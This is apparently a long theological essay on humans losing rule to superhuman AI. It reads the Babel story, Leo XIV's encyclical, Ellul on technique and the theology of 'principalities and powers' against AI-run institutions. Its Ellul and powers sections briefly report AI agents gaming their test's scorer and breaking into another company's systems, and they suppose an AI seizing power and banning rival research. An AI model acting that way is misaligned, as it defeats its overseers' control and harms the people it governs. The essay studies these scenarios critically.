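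The charge of abdication has limits. In Ezekiel 18 God says that a son will not suffer for his father's guilt, and someone born two generations into the handover has given up nothing. Nor do the people alive at the time share the fault equally. A finance minister knows more and can do more than a nurse who uses a chatbot to fill in forms. Collective responsibility is easiest to defend as a duty to organise. One household can't stop an economy from dispensing with human labour, but many people acting together perhaps could, and the duty to organise them falls most heavily on those with the most power.

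Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, though. If competition between companies and states defeats every joint limit on AI, humans will lose their rule without abdicating it. But if Jedlička is right that people can notice and resist, those who could have helped and didn't will have abdicated. This gives Carradini's complaint about inevitability more force than he claims for it, because a chief executive who says that nobody can stop AI also excuses himself from the charge of abdication.

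## Displacement as a new Babel

The builders in Genesis 11 set out to make themselves famous and stay together, and they end up scattered, though they never give up their rule and nobody usurps it. Readers who call superhuman AI a new Babel expect a similar reversal, in which humans build AI to gain control over their circumstances and lose control because they built it.

### The city on the plain

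In Genesis 11, everyone on earth speaks one language. People settle on a plain in Shinar, in Mesopotamia, where they bake bricks to use instead of stone. They decide to build a city, and a tower with its top in the heavens, because they want to make a name for themselves and are afraid of being scattered over the earth.

The writer mocks the tower by having God come down to see it. God remarks that the builders are one people with one language, that this is only the beginning, and that "Nothing that they propose will now be impossible for them" (verse 6). So he confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building the city. The writer connects the city's name, Babel (Hebrew for Babylon), with *balal*, a verb meaning to mix or confuse.

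The builders of Babel are scattered, as they feared, and the name they wanted becomes a pun on confusion. But no creature takes their place, and what they built doesn't turn against them. God stops the work himself. A believer might hope that he would also stop a dangerous AI in time, but God doesn't promise this in Genesis. After the flood he promises not to flood the earth again, but not to stop people whenever they build something reckless.

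### What the builders did wrong

Genesis never explains what was wrong with the tower. OUPblog points out that its height can't have troubled God much, since he had to come down to see it. Sefaria's *The Tower of Babel* reproduces a Talmudic passage in which the rabbis also notice the gap. One school suggested that the builders meant to climb up and strike the sky with axes to let the water out. Scholars in the land of Israel laughed at this and said the builders should then have built on a mountain.

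Most Jewish and Christian commentators have said that the builders' sin was pride, a reading that appears as early as the book of Jubilees, around 200 BC. The best evidence is that the builders want to make a name for themselves, while in the next chapter God promises to make Abram's name great. But the biblical scholar John Walton, writing in Christianity Today, finds nothing objectionable in wanting a legacy or in a family's reluctance to scatter. And the tower's "top in the heavens" may mean only that it was very tall, since Moses describes Canaanite cities similarly in Deuteronomy 9:1.

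Applied to AI, the pride reading puts the fault in the builders' motives. If one laboratory built a system to cure dementia and another built the same system to make its founder famous, this reading would condemn only the second, although either laboratory could lose control of its system.

Some scholars, among them Christoph Uehlinger, read the Babel story as an attack on empire, in which the single language stands for a conqueror's suppression of local languages and cultures. Dorrell writes in *A Biblical Response to Magnifica Humanitas* that Babylon considered itself and its god Marduk superior to all others, and that its great temple-tower seemed to join heaven to earth. A difficulty for this reading is that Genesis 11 mentions no king, army or conquered people, and the builders persuade one another to build. Applied to AI, the reading implies that most people would lose their share of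 rule to other people, through the companies and states that own the systems.

In 2007 the Old Testament scholar Theodore Hiebert argued that the builders had done nothing wrong. The Christian Century quotes his claim that there is "no support in the story for viewing God's actions as punishment". He thinks the story explains where the world's cultures came from, and that God wanted there to be many. Middleton (2022), in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, says that Hiebert challenged "pretty much all previous readings", and notes that André LaCocque took him to task in the same journal. Genesis 10 gives Hiebert some support, because there Noah's descendants spread out into nations with their own languages and nobody treats it as a disaster. Verse 6 is harder for him. If God only wanted variety, it is odd that he should worry about what the builders might be able to do next. (None of this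 depends on whether the events happened. Language historians seldom take the story seriously as an account of how languages diversified, as Oaks (2015), in *The tower of Babel account*, acknowledges.)

On Hiebert's reading, building AI is not a sin, but if everyone came to rely on one AI for advice, stories and laws, the cultural diversity God wanted would disappear, even if its makers meant well. Having many AIs, perhaps one for each culture, might preserve the cultures without keeping humans in charge of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence largely through competition, and there would be plenty of competition among many rival AIs.

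### The fallen brick

The rabbinic retelling in *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer* 24, written sometime between the seventh and eleventh centuries, comes closer to describing displacement than Genesis does. In it, the ruler Nimrod proposes the tower partly as a precaution. In the version the Steinsaltz Center quotes, he reasons that God can destroy only with water, so people will be safe if they build high enough.

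Rabbi Phineas then describes the building site. In the translation on Sefaria, the tower rises seven mils, or about seven kilometres, and workers carry bricks up the east side and come down the west. Nobody pays attention if a man falls and dies, but if a brick falls, the builders sit down and weep, and ask when another will come in its place. In Sefaria's Hebrew text, *Pirkei D'Rabbi Eliezer, Horev 24*, Abraham passes by, sees them building and curses them in God's name.

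Louis Ginzberg's retelling in *Legends of the Jews*, also on Sefaria, explains why the builders weep over a dropped brick. The climb to the top takes a year, so the brick takes a year to replace. The builders still make every decision themselves, and nobody in the passage orders them to care more about bricks than about people. But they decide everything for the sake of the tower, and by that standard a brick near the top is worth more than the man carrying it.

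A commentator quoted in Sefaria's *Hammer and a Nail* finds a similar mistake in the builders' politics. Because they shared one language and the same ideas, they came to see political society as the purpose of their lives, whereas people ordinarily build a city so that they can live in it.

A laboratory could get into this state long before it built anything superhuman. Suppose the whole staff comes in on a Sunday to deal with a crashed training run, while an engineer's breakdown prompts only an email from human resources. The project would already be governing the people in it, in the sense that its needs determined what they noticed. But mines and armies have treated people this way for centuries without AI, and the workers at Babel could presumably have stopped work and gone home. The legend is good evidence of how people come to serve what they are making, but it doesn't show that they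 would be unable to stop.

### Leo XIV's two building sites

Leo XIV opens *Magnifica Humanitas* by contrasting Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah. He asks people to choose "between constructing Babel or rebuilding Jerusalem" (paragraph 9, quoted in De Chirico, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV's "Magnifica Humanitas"*), not for or against technology.

In paragraph 7, Leo describes Babel as an effort that "arises from self-affirmation, sacrifices human dignity for efficiency" and tries to reach heaven without God's blessing. In paragraph 10, he names a "Babel syndrome", in which people idolise profit at the expense of the weak, impose a uniformity that cancels out differences, and pretend that a single language, "even a digital one", can translate everything about a person into data and performance.

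Nehemiah, a Jewish cupbearer to the Persian king Artaxerxes, gets permission to rebuild Jerusalem. As Dorrell retells it, he inspects the ruined walls by night and then invites people to join the work family by family. They finish in fifty-two days despite threats from local leaders. He also uses the goodwill he earns to get land returned to the poor and to reduce debt slavery. Nehemiah 3 lists who repaired which section, including a goldsmith, a perfumer and one man's daughters. Leo stresses that Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above".

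Leo returns to the contrast in paragraph 129 and again in paragraph 184, where Harvard Divinity School (2026) finds his central question, whether AI will rely "on power and pride" or whether people will rebuild patiently, "by safeguarding humanity and the common good". This question can be used to test particular projects. A health service that buys one diagnostic system, orders its nurses to follow it and counts patients per hour is building Babel. Even with the same software, it would be closer to Nehemiah if it asked nurses and patients what they needed and let each clinic adapt or refuse the system.

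Leo's Babel is therefore mainly about people who dominate other people and flatten the differences between them, and no machine rules anyone in it. The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development comes closer to displacement when it asks in its summary whether humanity will "let itself be guided by technology and progress" as its only principles. But people who follow a bad principle are still governing themselves, even if badly. So the Babel syndrome supports the claim that humans might forget what their rule is for, as the builders in the legend did. To object to an AI that actually governed, Leo would have to rely on his separate claim that technical power gives no right to govern.

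### Objections to Leo's reading

Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, argues in the magazine *America* that Leo misplaces the danger at Babel. He reads it as a story about people who forget where their power comes from, but she points to Genesis 11:6, where God is concerned that they really are powerful. In Genesis 3 God keeps immortality from humans, and at Babel, on her reading, he takes away their common language so that they can't concentrate too much power. The Hebrew supports her, because when God says that nothing the builders plan will be beyond them, he uses a rare verb that appears again in Job 42:2, where Job says that no purpose of God's can be thwarted.

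She also thinks uniformity is dangerous because it works, making people easier to monitor, predict and control when everyone's information passes through the same systems. Her reading of Babel fits superhuman AI better than one about empty boasting, because an AI that failed to do what its makers claimed wouldn't displace anybody. AI translation also gives people back some of the shared language that God took from the builders. AEI's *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language*, which draws on ancient Jewish sources, also finds the encyclical incomplete on the power of language.

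Chopra-McGowan also objects that Nehemiah was not so gentle. In chapter 13 he says of Judeans who had married outsiders, "I beat some of them and pulled out their hair." He manages imperial resources and enforces compliance, and his walls shut some people out as well as protecting those inside. She worries that he is a poor model for anyone who fears surveillance and central control.

Dorrell, writing for the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, concedes most of this. She accepts that the restoration excluded foreign spouses and that its centralised control carries dangers like those of AI. She still keeps Leo's reading, because in the early chapters Nehemiah listens, shares out the work and takes the side of people in debt. That is a fair defence, since Leo's text works, as Chopra-McGowan herself allows, more like a sermon than a commentary. But Nehemiah's coercive side may also be useful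 to Leo. In chapter 5 Nehemiah makes the creditors swear to give back what they have taken, and an official who wanted to restrain a rich AI company would need that sort of authority. Jake Dell, who calls Leo's shared standards a power grab in *Whose Dominion?*, would presumably object even more strongly to that use of Nehemiah.

De Chirico, an evangelical pastor in Rome, objects on different grounds. He says the sin at Babel was the rejection of God, and the confusion of languages only followed from it. Leo asks all people of good will to cooperate without first calling them to faith in Christ, so De Chirico thinks Leo wants "more of the fruit than the re-planting of the root". De Chirico adds that Nehemiah was addressing God's covenant people, not humanity in general. He is right about that, since Nehemiah tells the builders' opponents that they have no share in Jerusalem (Nehemiah 2:20).

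Rabbi Skorka, who belongs to the people Nehemiah was addressing, is more welcoming. In *A Jewish Reading of Magnifica Humanitas*, he receives the encyclical as a message for all of humanity and singles out its call for dialogue (Skorka, 2026). In *In 'Magnifica Humanitas,' Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world*, Del Brocco (2026) says that the people of Babel seek greatness through power and efficiency and lose communion with one another, which an unbeliever could recognise as a loss. De Chirico may be right about what would heal Babel completely, but limits on AI would come too late if they had to wait until its developers were converted.

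### Rival towers

Unlike the builders of Babel, those in the AI industry are already divided. If Babel's builders had belonged to competing firms, separating them would probably have sped up the work, because each firm would have hurried to finish before the others.

Suppose two laboratories each believe the other is careless. The first plans a year of safety tests, then hears that its rival is six months behind and cuts the tests to five months. The rival hears about this and drops most of its own. Each was building superhuman AI to keep it in careful hands, but neither has been careful. Like the people of Babel, they bring about what they feared. Pride is hardly necessary to explain this, since modest people in the same position might do the same, though there may be some pride in each laboratory's certainty that it is the careful one.

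The laboratories could escape by agreeing to slow down together. But on Chopra-McGowan's reading, a single body strong enough to stop every laboratory would itself be a dangerous concentration of power. Nehemiah 3 suggests another arrangement. Several of the builders repair the stretch of Jerusalem's wall opposite their own houses, and the stretches still join up. Countries could likewise inspect their own laboratories to a common standard. The arrangement would fail if one country neglected its inspections, just as a wall fails if one section is neglected.

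In the seizure case, Babel helps explain why people built the AI but explains little of what the AI does next. Someone who holds the pride reading could call the takeover a punishment, but it would be much harsher than the one at Babel. There, God leaves the builders alive and free, and spreads them over the earth that he had told humans to fill. They still rule the animals.

In the handover case the builders finish the city, its services work, people who speak different languages understand one another, and nobody scatters. Chopra-McGowan's reading still gives grounds for concern if one system runs the budget, the courts and the army. Leo's test is easier to pass, because officials could go from town to town as Nehemiah did, listen to every family, protect the weak and let each place keep its own customs. If every town then chose the AI and over two generations forgot how to manage without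 it, people would have lost their rule by following the way of Nehemiah.

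## Ellul on technique as a system that governs its makers

Jacques Ellul would not have been surprised if every town consulted its people and they all chose the AI. He (1912–1994) taught history and sociology at Bordeaux, was a leader in the French Resistance, and wrote theology as a Protestant layman. He thought that modern societies' own methods had taken away most of their people's power to choose otherwise long before anyone built a capable AI.

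Ellul made this case in *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French in 1954. He uses "technique" to mean all the methods that people choose for their efficiency, in every field. It includes machines, but also filing systems, advertising campaigns and athletes' training plans. The sociologist Robert Merton, in his foreword to the book, defines technique as "any complex of standardized means for attaining a predetermined result". A restaurant chain uses technique in this sense when it weighs the salt instead of letting cooks season by taste.

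Merton adds that on Ellul's account "no one wills it or arranges that it be so", so there is no usurper. It is also hard to accuse anyone of abdicating, because the people who adopt each new method are usually doing their jobs well.

### Why the best method leaves no choice

Ellul says the choice between methods has become automatic. Once people have compared them and found one clearly more efficient, they adopt it without really deciding to. In his example of surgery, doctors perform a new operation because it has become possible. A hospital could keep using the older operation, but it would have trouble explaining this to the patient.

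Technique also grows by what Ellul calls self-augmentation. Thousands of technicians make small improvements without a plan, and each improvement creates problems that other technicians then set out to solve. It's hard for any one of them to step aside. Ellul quotes an atomic scientist who stayed in his post because it gave him the use of "a special microscope which exists nowhere else". (An AI researcher with doubts about her employer might stay for the computers.)

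One technique also leads to another. With the flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733, weavers needed more yarn than spinners could supply. Spinning machines then produced more yarn than weavers could use, which led to the invention of a power loom. By 1977, when the French original of *The Technological System* (1980) was published, Ellul thought the links were so close that "Technology has become a system", and he attributed much of the joining of its parts to the computer.

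Ellul calls technique universal because it spreads to every country and into every part of life. States that keep older methods lose wars and markets to states that adopt newer ones, and experts who first directed factories are followed by experts who direct child-rearing. He also says technique is independent of moral judgment. People may object to a method on moral grounds, but their objection doesn't affect whether the method is chosen unless somebody can turn it into a measurable disadvantage.

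### Three thousand letters

Suppose a hospital advertises for a records clerk and receives 300 applications. Two people in the personnel office would need two weeks to read them, so the hospital buys software that ranks them in a minute. Applicants find out and start using AI to write letters that rank well. A letter now takes them no effort, so each applies to a hundred employers instead of ten, and the hospital's next advertisement brings in 3,000 applications. Reading those by hand would take nearly five months.

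The letters are also all equally good now, so they no longer help the hospital choose between applicants. The hospital adds a video interview scored by an AI, and the applicants practise for it with AI coaches. Then a rejected candidate sues. The hospital's lawyers advise the personnel manager to follow the scores, because the software can supply one for every applicant and she has only her impression that one of them seemed kind.

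Everyone here has behaved reasonably. But the manager can't go back to reading letters, because there are 3,000 of them, and an applicant who writes his own is competing with 2,999 people who didn't. The software helped to produce the number of letters that made it indispensable. The process took account of fairness only in a form that the software could record.

An economist would call this a coordination problem. A law could limit everyone to twenty applications a month, and the manager could start reading them again. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to weaken such a law. Ellul goes further and thinks people would stop wanting it. After ten years, hiring someone because she seemed kind might sound like favouritism. An agreement among employers would free the manager if competition were her only reason for using the software, but she won't think to ask for such an agreement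 if she has come to believe that only a score is a good reason to hire someone.

### Cain's city and the new sacred

Ellul mostly kept his faith out of his sociology and wrote about it in separate books. In *The Meaning of the City* (1970), he starts with Cain, whom God condemns to wander for killing his brother but also marks for protection. Cain then builds a city, which Ellul takes to mean that he does not trust God's protection and makes his own. For Ellul, the city stands for everything people build to be safe without God, and they then have to live as it requires.

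Genesis says only that Cain built a city and named it after his son, so Ellul supplies the motive himself. He doesn't want people to abandon cities, though. At the end of the Bible, God gives people a city, the new Jerusalem, and Ellul reads this as God taking what humans built in rebellion and remaking it.

In *The New Demons* (1975), Ellul argues that modern people are still religious and obey their own methods because they revere them. Technique took the sacredness out of forests and stars, he says, and people who needed something to revere transferred their reverence to technique. He thinks this reverence enslaves them more than the machines do. He had already written in *The Technological Society* that the modern worship of technique goes back to man's ancestral awe at "his own handiwork", which resembles the complaint about idols in Psalm 115.

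If reverence is the trouble, people can counter it by treating technique as ordinary. In an early lecture that Ted Lewis discusses in the Ellul Forum (2022), a journal of Ellul studies, Ellul applies this to the state. Once people see the state as papers, files, typewriters and offices, Ellul says, "we are much less ready to sacrifice the lives of human beings to it". The personnel manager could likewise remember that a score comes from a program the hospital bought from a supplier with a sales team, and sometimes ignore the score.

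Ellul doubts that people can manage this unaided, because the science, politics and education they use to judge technique have themselves become technical. For him, freedom can come only from God, who is outside the system. People do not have this freedom by nature but receive it from God, and they exercise it by resisting whatever determines them. In practice, Ellul recommends what he calls non-power, which means choosing not to do something one is able to do, as Jesus does in the wilderness when he declines to turn stones into bread.

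The theologian Marva Dawn, who translated several of Ellul's early articles, objected that he gave Christians an exclusive role, when other people can also expose a society's false values, according to the Ellul Forum. The history of Ellul's own book supports her point. Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World* and was not an orthodox Christian, recommended it to the Californian institute that arranged the translation. Ellul could reply that seeing the trap is easier than getting out of it, but he would then have to show that Christians get out more often than other people, and on the whole they seem to use the same software.

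### Guardini and the popes on untrained power

The Catholic theologian Romano Guardini gave a more hopeful account of the same problem. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), he wrote that people had gained power over things but had not yet learned to control that power. In a companion book on power the following year, he wrote that the human likeness to God lies in the capacity to rule, which God gives humans and for which they must answer to him. People who have power they don't know how to use are therefore failing at the task for which God made them. Guardini's remedy was to train people in a self-discipline equal to their new power.

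Pope Francis built on Guardini in *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, quoting him on people's lack of training in the use of power (para. 105). Francis uses the term "technocratic paradigm" for the habit of approaching everything as formless material for humans to master and possess (para. 106). He says it is hard to use technology without coming under the control of its internal logic (para. 108), which is close to Ellul's view. But he also says that people have the freedom to limit and direct technology, and gives the example of cooperatives of small producers that adopt less polluting methods (para. 112).

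Leo XIV returns to the technocratic paradigm in *Magnifica Humanitas* (paras. 92–94). The encyclical's opening appeal to choose between Babel and Jerusalem likewise assumes that people are free to do so.

Ellul rejected this sort of hope. In his last chapter, he names the philosopher Henri Bergson and the Catholic thinker Emmanuel Mounier, who wanted people to regain control of technology through "an additional quantity of soul". He accuses them of not understanding technique at all, and would probably have said the same to Guardini. The hospital, for example, might send its managers on a course about the responsible use of power, then judge the course by how much faster they filled vacancies.

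The popes have an advantage over Ellul because they can hold people responsible. Francis writes that new technologies give dominance over everyone else to those with the knowledge, and especially the money, to use them (para. 104). Ellul's account hardly depends on such people. That is a serious gap when a handful of companies own the most capable AI models and their executives make decisions that other people have to live with.

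### Fate, refusal and the meaning of "efficient"

Craig Hanks and Emily Kay Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, credit Ellul with separate theses about technological autonomy and technological determinism. The first concerns whether anything outside technique governs it, and the second how far technique determines what people and societies become. Critics have mostly attacked the second. Frank Elwell, a sociologist who published *Technique and Control* (2026), a study of Ellul, describes determinism as a standard academic charge against Ellul.

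Ellul invited the charge of fatalism. He writes of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided", and says that humans find "no exit" from it. He describes an average man of the 1950s who looks back on his adult life and finds "no point at which he himself ever made a decision". This is an odd claim given what had just happened in Bordeaux, where Ellul was writing in 1954. The previous August, postal workers there had started a strike that spread to millions of French public employees and forced the government to back down on pensions.

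Ellul answered the charge in a foreword to the American edition. He said he was describing the probable course of events if people did not rouse themselves, and he named three things that could change it: a war that left few survivors, a growing number of people who understood the threat and resisted it, or an intervention by God. This position is reasonable, but it conflicts with the last chapter, where nothing can restrain technique. Perhaps he exaggerated there to wake his readers up.

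By Ellul's own account, the classical Greeks could have turned their science into machines but chose not to. Even Archimedes, who did build machines, meant them to be destroyed once they had confirmed his calculations. Ellul admires this as self-control and calls it a peak of civilisation. He also mentions that the Greeks looked down on manual labour because slaves did it. This makes them an awkward model, since it is easier to reject labour-saving machines when other people do the labour.

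In a modern case, Austrians voted in a 1978 referendum against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The margin was about one percentage point, and the station never operated. Ellul might answer that Austrians later built a coal-fired station nearby and so merely exchanged one technique for another. But if he counts both accepting and refusing a reactor as evidence for his thesis, the example can't test it.

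A forecast in Ellul's book is a better test. He summarises predictions by American and Russian scientists, published in 1960, about the year 2000. The scientists expected governments to have banned natural reproduction by then and to be breeding the "highest human types" by artificial insemination. The method existed, and eminent people considered it the rational course. No country adopted the programme or a substitute for it.

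A defender could say, probably correctly, that selective breeding was never efficient because it didn't give people what they wanted from having children. But this shows that Ellul's central idea is vague, since a method can be efficient only for some purpose. One program might find the hospital a clerk within three days, while another might find a clerk who stays for ten years. The hospital has to decide which result it wants before it can tell which program is more efficient. Ellul replies that people lose sight of purposes as methods multiply. The hospital will probably buy the faster program, because it can measure hiring speed now but would have to wait ten years to measure how long a clerk stays. This claim is narrower than the claim that technique governs humanity, and more useful, because researchers could check whether organisations drift towards whatever they can measure.

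Ellul's term "technique" covers so much that it is hard to say what falls outside it. He even includes magic, because a magician repeats a fixed formula to get a definite result from the gods. Elwell tries to make the term more precise by distinguishing physical technology, organisation and goal-oriented thinking. The distinction helps us describe a society that refuses a machine but keeps the goal-oriented thinking behind it, as the Austrians arguably did.

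### Machines with goals

Ellul knew about machines that pursue goals, and quoted the writer Pierre de Latil on the automatic pilot, which corrects its own errors because its purpose is "artificially built into the machine". But Ellul classed the "thinking machines" of his day as "techniques of the second degree, and nothing more", by which he meant methods for coping with the effects of other methods. A company that uses one AI to watch another is still using a technique of the second degree.

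He also described technicians who would try to calculate the missing purposes by measuring human needs and leaving out whatever they could not put into numbers. Russell's proposal for safe AI looks uncomfortably like such a "technical inquiry into ends", since his machines would infer what people want from how they behave. His machines would stay uncertain about the answer, which is more modest than the table of needs Ellul had in mind. But what people want can differ from what they ought to want, and Ellul would doubt that the second could be learned from their behaviour.

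Elwell expects general AI to extend the trend that Ellul described. He argues that bureaucratic organisations developed recent surveillance and computing technology for their own use and can exploit it best, so AI will add to their power and control. He thinks large organisations already pursue "organizational rather than human goals". An AI agent would presumably pursue those goals without getting tired or having second thoughts. On this reading, AI confirms Ellul's thesis largely regardless of whether the agents have wills of their own.

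More capable agents could still change the thesis. Ellul's system needs human beings, if only as a slot machine needs a coin. Its growth took thousands of technicians, and one of his hopes was that enough people would see what was happening and resist. Resistance works partly because the system depends on people's work. If AI systems came to do most of the research that improves AI, as Anthropic's figures suggest they have begun to, technique would augment itself more literally than Ellul meant, and resistance by technicians would matter less.

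An AI with goals of its own would also give the system a ruler, which it has always lacked. Technique as Ellul describes it has no final goal, but Russell's machine does, and after seizing power it might halt technical progress altogether, for instance by forbidding any research that could produce a rival. People would then live under something that overrode the search for better methods whenever this suited its objective, and Ellul's book would no longer describe their situation. He could still argue that if the developers had chosen that objective because they could measure it, the ruler was itself a product of technique. The OpenAI agents' interest in their test's scorer is at least a small example of a measure replacing a purpose.

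The handover case does not require a machine with a will and is much closer to what Ellul had in mind, because each step is the choice of a better method. Ellul would mainly dispute the starting point, since he doubted that ministers were governing in the first place. But Kingsland's councillors had at least enough control to repeal their ordinance.

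## Principalities and powers in AI-run institutions

As a theologian, Ellul used the New Testament term "principalities and powers" for methods and institutions that govern the people who made them. He counted technique, money and the state among these powers, which Christians interpret as spiritual beings, institutions, or both. According to the Ellul Forum, Marva Dawn, who wrote her doctoral thesis on this part of his work, argued that the powers connect his sociology with his theology. Other theologians found the powers in companies, universities and government departments. They described people losing control of institutions they supposedly ran, and explained this without reference to machines.

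### The story of the powers

English Bibles use "principalities" or "rulers" for the Greek *archai*, and "powers" or "authorities" for *exousiai*. The writer of Colossians includes both among the things God created through Christ and for him (1:16), and later says that God disarmed them and made a public show of them through the cross (2:15). The writer of Ephesians tells Christians that they are not contending "against flesh and blood" but against principalities, powers and "the world rulers of this present darkness" (6:12), in the translation that Sojourners' *Shadow Mirror and Mime* uses. (Both letters name Paul as their author, which many scholars doubt, especially for Ephesians.)

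Theologians have turned these verses into a story. According to *Some Theses on the Church in North America Today (6)* (2016), God designed the powers "to make and keep human life human", but they rebelled, tried to rule creation, and enslaved humanity. Christ defeated them on the cross and is now returning them to their proper work through the church. In other versions, God will permanently subdue the powers, based on 1 Corinthians 15:24, where Christ does away with every ruler and authority before the end.

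A law court's proper job, for example, is to settle disputes fairly. On this account, the court has fallen when its judges leave an innocent man in prison because admitting the mistake would embarrass it.

The rebellion is the least certain part of the story, since neither letter describes one. Readers infer it because God would otherwise have no reason to disarm what he had made. But the first readers of Ephesians clearly thought that strong and hostile rulers stood over them. They would have disagreed with the claim in Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that more capable beings had never threatened humans' power to make decisions before AI.

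### Berkhof, Stringfellow and Wink

In *Christ and the Powers* (1953), the Dutch theologian Hendrik Berkhof argued that Paul inherited a belief in ranks of angels but cared much more about what the powers do than about what they are. Berkhof took the powers to be the structures that hold human life together, such as law, custom, public opinion and the state. People need these structures, which go wrong when they are treated as ultimate. Berkhof had studied in Berlin in 1937, where he felt that the ideas of race and nation were almost literally in the air. He thought the crucifixion had exposed the powers, because Jewish law, the temple and Roman justice, which people revered as the best of their kind, all had a part in killing the Son of God. On his account, once people stop revering the state in this way, it can go back to being merely useful.

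William Stringfellow came to the subject from legal practice. He graduated from Harvard Law School and in 1956 moved into a Harlem tenement to represent poor clients (Loftin, 2025, *Political demons*). He said that his friends and clients there first made him aware of the powers, because they experienced the mafia and its drug dealers as a predatory force invading their families (Sojourners). In *Free in Obedience* (1964), he counts institutions, ideologies and images among the powers. By an image he means something such as the public figure of Marilyn Monroe, which outlived the actress and took on "a new and, some would say, more vigorous life" (quoted in Goroncy, *William Stringfellow, Free in Obedience*). Berkhof speaks of structures, but Stringfellow speaks of "creatures" with their own autonomy and accuses them of a "usurpation of human life" (1973, *An Ethic for Christians and Other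 Aliens in a Strange Land*).

The American biblical scholar Walter Wink published a trilogy on the powers between 1984 and 1992. He held that every power has an outer side, such as offices and budgets, and an inner side, its spirit, and that neither exists without the other. He compared this spirit to the mood of a mob at a football match, which comes into being only when the crowd gets angry enough. In Revelation 2 and 3, John writes to the angel of each of seven churches, and Wink took the angel to be the congregation's collective character. *Unmasking the Powers by Walter Wink* (2026) describes this reading as useful for explaining how a church can have faithful members and still go wrong as a body.

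Wink was the most hopeful of the three about reform, because he thought people could redeem an institution by confronting its spirit. Berkhof wanted to limit the powers to a modest role. Stringfellow expected only brief periods of freedom from them before the end of history, though he insisted that they were fallen, not evil in themselves.

Dawn thought Wink had reduced the powers to the inner aspect of institutions and left out the cosmic battle in Ephesians. She had a similar worry about Ellul, whose earlier view she preferred. He had once written that no social or economic analysis explains the hold political power has on people, and that "another power intervenes" and uses political power. But in 1987 he wrote to her that the powers exist as manifestations "and not as beings", and that no angel reigns over the world through money or the state. He still held that something in them exceeds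 nature, because it leads to revolt against God.

### Leaders without dominion

Stringfellow's main claim is that people think they run institutions when the institutions run them. He says the moral principle of every institution is its own survival, and he includes corporations, unions, universities and even churches. In passages quoted in *The William Stringfellow Project* (Beck, 2012), he argues that everyone connected with an institution, including its customers, comes under pressure to serve its survival, and that everything else must finally give way to it.

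Stringfellow thinks the people at the top are the first victims. *Stringfellow on American leaders* (2009) reproduces a passage in which he calls generals, industrialists and politicians "quite ordinarily moral" but also the most obvious prisoners in American society. He describes them as "in nominal command, but bereft of dominion". Dominion is also the word for what God grants humans in Genesis 1, so Stringfellow is describing human displacement from rule half a century before capable AI existed.

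President Lyndon Johnson seems to fit the description, but he could have withdrawn American troops from Vietnam. In May 1964 he told his national security adviser that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for and didn't think "we can get out". By the time he left office, more than half a million American troops were there. He was afraid of what withdrawal would do to him and his country, which is different from having no choice.

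In the handover case, even a minister willing to accept any consequence couldn't take the decisions back. Stringfellow's phrase therefore fits that minister better than it fits most of the leaders he had in mind.

### A housing agency without caseworkers

Suppose a housing agency employs 600 caseworkers. The government threatens to close it unless it cuts wrongful payments, so the director tells her staff to refuse any claim with a document missing. Many of them do. Others ring the landlord for a copy of the lease, or overlook a missed deadline when the claimant has small children. Then the agency gives the work to an AI, which applies the rule to every claim. Wrongful payments fall and the agency survives. A year later the director learns how many families the rule has made homeless. She has the authority to drop it, but wrongful payments would rise, the government would close the agency,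 and no person still knows how to process the claims.

Nobody in this story wanted families to lose their homes. The director protected the agency, as Stringfellow would expect, and the AI removed the leeway caseworkers had used to soften the result.

In Stringfellow's account, institutions rule people by demanding their service, which he calls "an invitation to bondage". The AI-run agency also differs from this account in that it has dismissed its 600 caseworkers and no longer demands their service. The dismissal freed them from that bondage, but it also ended their influence over what the agency does.

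Stringfellow says that institutions often claim their demands are for a person's own good, and that the demands are no less dehumanizing for that. He could give this answer to people who are content in the handover case, but it applies only if the AI makes demands of them. An AI that governs people well and needs nothing from them makes hardly any.

On Wink's account, an institution's spirit arises among the people in it, so an agency without staff may have no spirit, or only the habits its AI picked up from its developers and the text they trained it on. Such an agency might be easier to redeem, because a developer can rewrite an AI's instructions in an afternoon, whereas changing the habits of 600 caseworkers takes years. According to Palladium, Anthropic gives its models a written "constitution" and asked the Catholic Church for advice on it, which resembles writing a letter to an institution's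 angel. But somebody still has to want the change. The director kept her rule because she was afraid of closure, and new instructions for the AI wouldn't remove that fear.

### What AI might have to do with the powers

Some Christians suspect that AI is itself a power. Anglican.Ink's *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025) asks whether AI, or at least the vision of an evil superintelligence, has something demonic about it. Andy Crouch, a writer on theology and culture, told the National Association of Evangelicals that Christians need "an angelology and a demonology for our age" to understand how non-human intelligences affect people, though he also hopes AI could free office workers from their screens. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), religionprof worries less about AI rebelling than about humans treating their own handiwork as divine. The later Ellul thought the powers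 exist only in relation to people, so in his view that reverence might be enough to make AI a power.

Loftin draws three marks of a demonic power from Stringfellow. It operates as if it had a life and will of its own, it gives its servants titles and trappings while using them for its own purpose, and that purpose is death. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems appeared to have the first mark. But an AI model doesn't hand out titles, and it is hard to see death as the purpose of a program that sorts housing claims. The company that owns the model fits the second mark much better. An AI character such as Sydney, which outlived the Microsoft chatbot it came from, may come closer to being the kind of power Stringfellow calls an image.

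A more cautious claim is that AI serves powers that already exist. *What does AI reveal about creation and vocation?* (Kim, 2026) calls AI a new arena for "long-standing patterns of power and extraction". In *Something Happened By Us* (The New Atlantis, 2022), Alan Jacobs wrote that algorithms and learning machines serve "the cosmic powers", which he declined to picture as invisible villains. The pastor Casey Shutt, by contrast, argues in *AI and the Forces of Darkness* (Mere Orthodoxy) that even if AI is only a tool, a spiritual intelligence could be using it. He is taking up the novelist Paul Kingsnorth's suspicion that people are summoning something through AI. His evidence is that most fears about AI involve deception, from student cheating to faked videos, and that Jesus calls the devil the father of lies. This evidence is weak, because people also deceive one another with pen and paper,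 and the problem Russell describes, a badly written objective, doesn't involve deception.

Kim's version is much easier to defend, but it leaves humans in charge of other humans. It describes displacement only when combined with Stringfellow's claim that the people in charge are captives too.

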